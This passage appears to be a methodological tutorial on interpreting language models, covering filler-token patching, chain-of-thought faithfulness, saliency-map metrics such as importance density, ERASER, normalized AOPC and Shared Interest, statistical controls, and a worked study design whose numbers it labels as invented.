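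Attention alone doesn't prove that the filler carries anything, so Brauer and colleagues tested it with a form of activation patching. They used 500 pairs of questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", with both questions in a pair adding the same number to different facts. They copied the internal states at 100 filler dots from one run into the other. In the second run, the answer to the first question rose from 96th to 11th place among the possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. Since the dots were the same in both runs, the difference must come from the internal states. These tasks have clear intermediate values, and it would be harder to find out what the filler carries in an ethical judgment.

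Given these results, inspecting only the meaningful words in a saliency map can be misleading. Suppose fine-tuning moves some information from the word "wrong" to the line break after it. A list of top tokens that omits punctuation and whitespace as noise would show "wrong" losing influence, and a reader might conclude that the model no longer uses the information. Reporting the total score on punctuation and whitespace for both models would reveal such a shift.

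### Whether the text means what it says

Even ordinary words in a chain of thought may work differently for the model than for a reader. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to a person whose memory is wiped every ten seconds and who can add one word to a whiteboard between wipes. The person would write whatever helped with the next step, perhaps in a private code, and would leave out most of the thinking in between.

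They illustrate this with a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each number is calculated from all the earlier ones. The program writes 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 before it reaches 42. It needs these numbers to calculate 42, but they don't show which formula it used. Another program could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one. It would write 11, 11, 12, 15 and 24, which would look wrong to a reader, and still get the right result.

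The argument shows that reasoning text can be useful without having its ordinary English meaning, but not that language models use such codes. A result from Brauer and colleagues suggests that written numbers can mean what they appear to mean. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its steps for a system of equations, each intermediate value became readable in the model's internal states just before the model wrote it. This is weaker evidence about a phrase like "I need to reconsider this approach", which contains no value to look for in those states. Levy and colleagues suggest that such a phrase might encode something other than a change of mind.

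Researchers can test whether the meaning of a written reasoning step affects a model's answer by changing the step. Si and colleagues trained a version of Llama 2 to reflect before refusing. When asked about killing a Python process, it wrote that this was a programming operation and then answered the question. A researcher could paraphrase that sentence, replace it with one about the weather, or replace it with a false claim that the user wants to hurt someone, then let the model continue. If the model answers after the paraphrase but refuses after the false claim, the sentence's meaning affects its decision. If it answers in all three cases, the reflection probably had little effect on its answer, even if it sounds sensible.

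## Checking a case study with measurements

A pair of saliency maps can be a good start for a study if the researchers then measure what the maps seem to show. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023), who are not the group that ran the GPT-J experiment, did this in *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following*. They studied LLaMA, which had learned only to continue text, and Vicuna, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions.

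Wu and colleagues' first example was a prompt asking for the tone of an email. Both models began by repeating the email. Vicuna then described its tone, but LLaMA failed to. Each model's attribution map had a row for every prompt token and a column for every response token. In Vicuna's map, the rows for the instruction were generally the brightest, while the email's rows were bright only in places, mostly where the model was copying them. Wu and colleagues hypothesized that instruction words keep contributing throughout a response when a model does what the user wants.

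### The importance density

To test this, they needed one number for each prompt token. They started from erasure, defining the importance of prompt token $n$ for response token $m$ as

$$I_{n,m} = p(y_m \mid x, y_{<m}) - p(y_m \mid x_{\setminus n}, y_{<m})$$

and approximated it with gradient times input. Because these scores depend on how confident the model is about each response token, they rescaled them so that the highest-scoring prompt token always gets 10:

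$$S_{n,m} = \left\lceil \frac{10\, I_{n,m}}{\max_{n'} I_{n',m}} \right\rceil$$

The brackets mean rounding up. They then set every score of 7 or less to zero, so a prompt token counts only if its importance is more than 70% of the highest. The importance density of a prompt token combines its remaining scores over the whole response:

$$a_n = \frac{\sum_m S_{n,m}}{\left(\sum_m S_{n,m}^4\right)^{1/4}}$$

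A word that scores 10 for a single response token has a density of 10/10 = 1. If it scores 10 for sixteen response tokens, the density is 160/20 = 8. Density is therefore higher for words that matter to many response tokens, as the hypothesis requires. Wu and colleagues state the opposite, that of two words with the same total score, the one with the higher maximum has the higher density. That would be true if the exponent were below 1. With an exponent of 4, scores of 9 and 9 give a density of 1.68, and scores of 10 and 8 give 1.65.

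They marked by hand the instruction sentences in prompts from three datasets and judged whether each response followed the instruction. The table shows the average density of the instruction words in Vicuna's responses, normalized again to make prompts comparable.

| Dataset | Followed | Not followed | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 1.23 | 0.89 | 0.00014 |
| LIMA | 1.62 | 1.28 | 0.0000043 |
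| MT-Bench | 1.46 | 0.93 | 0.00023 |

They also compared the two models:

| Dataset | Vicuna | LLaMA | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 1.13 | 0.94 | 0.000019 |
| LIMA | 1.56 | 1.27 | 0.000000000000025 |
| MT-Bench | 1.34 | 1.18 | 0.038 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that Vicuna follows instructions better because it identifies the instruction words more accurately and uses them to guide its response.

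### What the density leaves open

These measurements are much better evidence than the pair of maps, since they cover hundreds of prompts and could have shown no difference. But the text describes only two of the three differences as significant, although all three p-values are below 0.05. A one-sided test that treats the two models' responses as unrelated samples roughly reproduces the MT-Bench p-value from the published averages and spreads. A two-sided test would give about 0.08, which may be why the text doesn't call the MT-Bench difference significant. Both models answered the same prompts, so a paired test would have suited the data better.

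The comparison between models may also add little to the comparison between good and bad responses. On two datasets, LLaMA's average density is close to the average for Vicuna's failures (0.94 versus 0.89 on Self-Instruct, and 1.27 versus 1.28 on LIMA). Vicuna may have a higher density only because more of its responses are helpful. Comparing the models only on prompts where both succeeded would test this. If the densities were equal there, instruction tuning would have changed how often the model succeeds, but there would be no evidence that it changed how the model uses the instruction when it succeeds.

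The density was also measured on each model's own response, so it partly reflects what the model wrote. The labels add to this problem because a response counted as "followed" if it contained any information that could help answer the question, even if badly organized, and as "not followed" if it rambled or repeated itself. A lower density in repetitive text may therefore be due to the repetition itself.

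Rescaling removes information about the size of the effect. If every prompt word lost nine tenths of its influence and the model relied on its own earlier text instead, the density would stay the same, because the highest-scoring prompt word would still get 10. The density therefore shows only that instruction words more often scored near the top among the prompt words, not that the instruction as a whole gained influence over the response.

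Wu and colleagues also had to decide which words were the instruction. They marked whole sentences, including background information, so an "instruction" could contain many words that aren't part of a command. Instructions also tend to come at the beginning or end of a prompt, where words may score higher anyway. The researchers found that the beginnings and ends of sentences had higher densities than the middles in every model, but they measured position only within each sentence, which doesn't show whether the instruction's position in the prompt matters.

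Two of Wu and colleagues' own examples don't fit the hypothesis. In one, Vicuna successfully rewrote a wordy sentence, but the only instruction words with lasting influence were "The sentence you", not "Rewrite". Wu and colleagues suggest that the model was only pretending to follow the instruction, but it is at least as likely that the scores missed the words that mattered. In the other example, the instruction scored highly throughout, but Vicuna only repeated the question in different forms.

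Even a perfect correlation between density and success wouldn't show that attending to the instruction causes success, because a long or confusing prompt could lower both. An intervention gives more direct evidence. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) reports that increasing a model's attention to its instructions generally made it follow them better, although too large an increase can make it neglect the rest of the prompt.

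Later research also suggests that instruction tuning doesn't simply make models use the prompt more. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) studied what three base models and their instruction-tuned versions do when a statement in the prompt contradicts what they learned in training. They disabled and patched attention heads (the units that move information between positions) and found that tuning mostly changed the strength of heads that already handled such conflicts. The tuned models were much more likely than the base models to reject a short false statement in the prompt.

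### Totals for a fixed group of words

To guard against singling out whichever word happened to change, a researcher can choose a group of words before seeing any maps and add up their scores. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) applied this check to a system that predicts a user's rating of a film from a written profile of the user's tastes. The aim was to test whether maps of the profile's most influential words show which preferences the system had learned to use. The researchers fixed a list of genre words in advance and divided the average attribution of those words by the average for all other words. They then repeated the calculation on versions of the model that should not have learned any preferences.

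| Version | Genre words relative to other words | Rank correlation with the fine-tuned model | Top 20 words in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 0.55 | – | – |
| Before fine-tuning | 0.38 | 0.45 | 11 |
| Random weights | 1.17 | 0.23 | 11 |
| Fine-tuned, profile words shuffled | 1.12 | 0.81 | 10 |

The relative score of genre words rose from 0.38 to 0.55 with fine-tuning, but the first two rows alone don't show that these words became more important. Genre words still scored about half as much as other words, and none was in the top 20, where "widescreen" came first. A model with random weights gave them a higher relative score. The paper concludes that its maps describe the attribution method and don't isolate anything learned in fine-tuning. The maps' correlation with the random model's was only 0.23, so they did differ a good deal, but not by scoring genre words higher.

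The researchers confirmed these doubts by altering the profiles. When they rewrote a romance fan's profile to include a mild taste for action, the predicted ratings of romance, action and crime films all rose by 0.19 to 0.20 points on a five-point scale. The system had learned how generously a user rated films but very little about which films the user would like.

A fixed list of words may omit the ones that matter, and its total score can stay the same while one listed word gains what another loses. Negative scores can also cancel positive ones. Reporting both the sum of the scores and the sum of their absolute values would reveal this cancellation.

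### Removing the highlighted words

Erasure tests ask whether the highlighted words matter to the output at all. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for highlighted evidence in text, uses two measures. If $F$ is the probability of the model's original answer and $r$ is the set of highlighted words, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = F(x) - F(x_{\setminus r})$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = F(x) - F(r)$$

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the highlighted words should hurt the prediction. Sufficiency should be low, because those words alone should nearly preserve the prediction. *ERASER* averages the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens to avoid depending on a single cutoff, and gives the results for random scores as a reference.

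Comparison with random words is essential because removing almost any words can disturb a model. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) compares the highlighted words with 50 random sets of the same size. In its example, a model rates the review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" positive with a probability of 0.78. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" lowers the probability to 0.72, so sufficiency is 0.06, and these two words do better than 92% of the random sets. Replacing the other words with words from other reviews, instead of deleting them, lowers the probability to 0.61, and the highlighted words then do better than only 68% of the random sets.

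The researchers tested the highlighted words by deleting the rest of the text, using seven language models, four English tasks and two kinds of score (attention and gradients). The highlighted words did worse than random ones in 18 of the 56 combinations. Fourteen of these involved gradient scores, which were often high for words like "a" at the start of a sentence. Six of the 18 results were less than three points below even, so "worse than random" overstates those cases.

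Whether words were deleted or replaced could reverse the conclusion. For Llama 3.2 on a task like the one in the "sweeney" example, attention beat random words 86% of the time with deletion but only 43% with replacement. On long film reviews, replacement usually gave the better result. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both results and treating a large gap between them as uncertainty about the method.

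Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) explain in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* why attributions can be unreliable when erasure produces unnatural text. Suppose someone trains a model to judge the sentiment of single words, then explains its predictions by replacing each word with a mask token. Every explanation depends on the model's output for the mask. Because the mask never appeared in training, that output comes largely from the model's random starting weights and other settings. Two models trained from different starting weights could agree on every real word and still receive different attributions.

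Their remedy, adding texts with most of the words removed to the training data, lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. This works for someone building a new classifier, but in a before-and-after study it would mean changing both models before comparing them. Huang and Chan offer a different control: they mask words while freezing the attention pattern from the full prompt. This removes the masked words' content without letting the model redirect its attention to other words.

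Erasure scores are also hard to compare between models, even when the text stays natural. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) show this in *Normalized AOPC* with two models whose output is a weighted sum of the inputs, so the correct attributions are known exactly. The researchers remove inputs one at a time and average the drop in output. They remove the most important inputs first to measure comprehensiveness and the least important first to measure sufficiency.

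| Weights of the four inputs | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.35 |

Both explanations are perfect, but the model that relies mainly on one input gets better scores. If retraining makes a model rely on fewer words, its explanations will seem more faithful than before. The scores also depend on how a model combines words, so a change from "either word is enough" to "both words are needed" would alter them.

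Edin and colleagues correct for this by finding the lowest and highest averages that any order of removal could produce, and reporting where the actual result falls between them:

$$\text{normalized score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}$$

Both models in the table then get 1 for comprehensiveness and 0 for sufficiency, the best possible scores. Trying every order is feasible only for very short texts, so the researchers use a search that keeps the most promising orders at each step. They found eleven published studies that had compared unnormalized scores across models.

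### Agreement with evidence that people marked

Researchers often want to know whether a model uses the same evidence as a person. Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2022), in *Shared Interest*, measure the overlap between the set $S$ of highlighted features and the set $G$ that people marked as relevant:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|G \cup S|}, \qquad \text{GTC} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|G|}, \qquad \text{SC} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|S|}$$

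IoU (intersection over union) measures overall agreement between a saliency map and the words people marked as evidence. Ground truth coverage (GTC) is the share of the marked words that the map highlights, and saliency coverage (SC) is the share of the highlighted words that people marked. If people mark four words and the map highlights two of them and no others, IoU is 0.5. It is also 0.5 if the map highlights all four and four others. GTC rises from 0.5 in the first case to 1 in the second, while SC falls from 1 to 0.5.

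Boggust and colleagues combine the measures with whether the model was right, which gives eight patterns.

| Overlap | Model is right | Model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High IoU | Human aligned | Confuser |
| High SC, low GTC | Sufficient subset | Insufficient subset |
| High GTC, low SC | Context dependent | Context confusion |
| Low IoU | Sufficient context | Distractor |

Counting these patterns across a whole dataset makes it harder to rely on a few chosen maps. A dermatologist used these patterns to review the results of a program that classified skin lesions. The "sufficient context" images included many that the program had correctly called benign because of artifacts beside the lesion, which appeared only in the benign images. The dermatologist could accept a few such cases but said "I would discard the model" after seeing how many there were.

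A before-and-after claim can be checked by making the same counts in both models to see whether "sufficient context" has become rarer. A drop would not show that the new model reasons like a person, since a program that only counts shared words could highlight the right words in the "sweeney" pair. The human evidence can also be wrong. A researcher who used the tool on beer reviews found several with incomplete or incorrect marks.

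*ERASER* treats this kind of agreement as a measure of plausibility, and Boggust and colleagues leave the faithfulness of the attribution method to other tests. Basu and Chakraborty tested whether plausibility and faithfulness are correlated. In three models, the correlation between a map's overlap with human evidence and its success against random words was between -0.04 and 0.04. With about 400 examples per model, they could have missed a small correlation but probably not one above 0.14.

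### Altered prompts and control models

Changing the prompt tests the model's behavior directly, without relying on an attribution method. It can rule out the claim that a word has no effect, or that its effect is the same in two models. An edit rarely changes only one thing, so it helps to try several replacements, as well as an edit of the same size that shouldn't change the answer.

A control model helps test whether the training data caused the change. Randomizing the weights, as Adebayo and colleagues did, shows whether a pattern requires any learning, but it is too weak a test for a claim about fine-tuning. A placebo model, such as the copy that Ciaperoni and colleagues trained on correct medical advice, is more informative.

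Different placebos exclude different explanations. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) trains models to state which pieces of information influenced their answers. Its control model receives the same training, except that each example is paired with the statement from another, randomly chosen example. The control still learns the format and style of the statements, so any advantage of the properly trained model must come from matching statements to the right examples. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) compares fine-tuning on documents selected for their predicted bad influence with fine-tuning on random ones. This controls for the effect of further training, but not for the style or topic of the selected documents.

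### The dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on language models produces false findings like those in a 2009 neuroscience experiment. In that experiment, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many spots and some passed by chance.

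The paper demonstrates this with an untrained BERT model whose weights were all random. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, averaged the internal states in each layer, and found the main directions in which the averages varied. Some of these directions correlated with whether the review was positive (p < 0.05). A simple classifier trained on the states could also predict the sentiment to some extent.

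With so many combinations of layer and direction, some will pass by chance. The usual correction divides the threshold by the number of tests and would remove nearly all of them. The paper calls this the easy case and distinguishes four ways an explanation can fail. The examples here apply those four ways to saliency maps.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Estimation error | A word's score rises in one training run and falls in the next |
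| Misspecification | One score per word cannot represent a rule about two words together |
| Non-identifiability | "Late" and "broken" score 0.5 each, whether the model needs both words or either one |
| Mismatch between measure and claim | Instruction words score higher, and the researcher reports that the model understands instructions |

Correcting for multiple tests addresses only part of the first failure. Ten thousand more refund requests containing both "late" and "broken" would make the average scores very precise, but those scores would still fit both refund rules.

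A result can also be far too strong to be chance and still reveal little about what a model has learned. The researchers trained classifiers to predict sentiment from the internal states of a fully trained BERT, and the classifiers did much better than guessing at every layer. The researchers then repeated this on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. No layer of the trained BERT gave significantly better results than the random copies. A likely reason is that even random layers pass on some information about which words are in a review, and words like "terrible" help a lot in predicting sentiment.

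The test they propose works for any measure $T$ of how well an explanation fits. They compute it for the real model and for $B$ control models, and then calculate

$$p = \frac{1 + (\text{number of control models with a fit at least as good})}{B + 1}$$

For saliency maps, $T$ could be the correlation between the scores and the measured effects of replacing words. With 20 control models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. Random networks take almost no compute to make, but 20 placebo models require 20 rounds of fine-tuning.

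Non-identifiability requires different experiments. The paper's example is a network in which two parts, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is on if either part is on. An explanation that mentions only A and one that mentions only B both predict every output correctly, and they are equally simple, so preferring the simpler one doesn't help. But if a researcher forces A on while the input is off, the output comes on, which rules out the explanation that mentions only B. Doing the same to B rules out the explanation that mentions only A.

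One objection is that the field needs better methods more than statistics. The paper argues in reply that many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines, are statistical controls that researchers introduced one case at a time. It doesn't require statistical tests for exploratory work, which looks for hypotheses. On that view, the conclusion about instruction tuning needed a significance test, but the maps of the email did not.

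### A complete study design

Suppose researchers fine-tune a chat model on harmless requests that contain alarming words, each paired with a helpful answer. They want to claim that the model's refusals now depend less on such words. The numbers in this example are invented.

Before computing any scores, the researchers list 40 alarming words and a neutral replacement for each, such as "stop" for "kill". They collect 4,000 new harmless requests that contain at least one listed word and draw 200 at random. Judging by the variation in a pilot with 30 other requests, 200 should give an interval of about 0.25 on either side of the average.

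Researchers fine-tune five copies of the model with different seeds. They also train five placebo copies on the same number of harmless requests, which have helpful answers but no alarming words. If the placebo copies change as much as the first five, the model has simply become more willing to answer.

Every copy gets the same chat template and the same target, which is the log probability of a stored refusal minus that of a stored helpful opening. For each request $i$, the researchers use integrated gradients to compute $G_i$, the total score of the listed words, and average it over the five copies of each kind. The paired difference is

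$$d_i = G_i^{\text{trained}} - G_i^{\text{placebo}}$$

They write down two predictions. The first is that the 95% interval for the average difference will lie entirely below −0.5. The second is that replacing the listed words will lower the refusal rate less in the trained copies than in the placebos, by at least 5 percentage points.

| Invented results | Original | Placebo copies | Trained copies |
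|---|---|---|---|
| Total score of the listed words | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Total score of as many other words, chosen at random | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Harmless requests refused | 30% | 26% | 8% |
| Harmless requests refused after replacing the listed words | 7% | 7% | 5% |
| Harmful requests refused | 96% | 95% | 94% |

The listed words lost 1.2 points compared with the original model, but a quarter of that loss also occurred in the placebos. The average paired difference is −0.9. If the differences have a standard deviation of 1.8, the 95% interval is

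$$-0.9 \pm 1.97 \times \frac{1.8}{\sqrt{200}} = -0.9 \pm 0.25$$

or −1.15 to −0.65. This interval covers the choice of requests but ignores differences between training runs. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* warns about the same problem in its own results, since hundreds of responses from one fine-tuned model are not hundreds of independent trials. A remedy is to draw new samples repeatedly from the data, as *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) does when it resamples whole groups of related examples 10,000 times. Here the researchers resample both requests and training runs, and the interval widens to between −1.2 and −0.6. The first prediction still holds.

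They can also compare the runs directly. The five trained copies have average scores from 1.0 to 1.4, and the five placebos from 1.9 to 2.3. There are 252 ways to divide ten copies into two groups of five, and only one puts the five lowest scores in the trained group. If the two kinds of training had the same effect, the probability of this result would be 1/252, or about 0.004.

The results from the altered prompts are consistent with the scores. Replacing the listed words lowers the refusal rate by 19 points in the placebos and by 3 points in the trained copies, so the second prediction also holds. The scores of the random words hardly changed, so a general shrinking of the scores is an unlikely explanation. The check includes harmful requests because a model that never refused anything would also pass the other tests.

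The researchers decided in advance which examples to print. They sort the 200 requests by $d_i$ and show the 20th, 100th and 180th, using the first trained copy and the first placebo. All the examples use the same color scale and include the raw scores. Each caption gives the request's rank and its value of $d_i$. If the differences roughly follow a bell curve, those values will be about −3.2, −0.9 and 1.4, so in the last example the alarming words matter more after training. The same is true of about 62 of the 200 requests, so the researchers could have filled a figure with convincing examples of the opposite conclusion.
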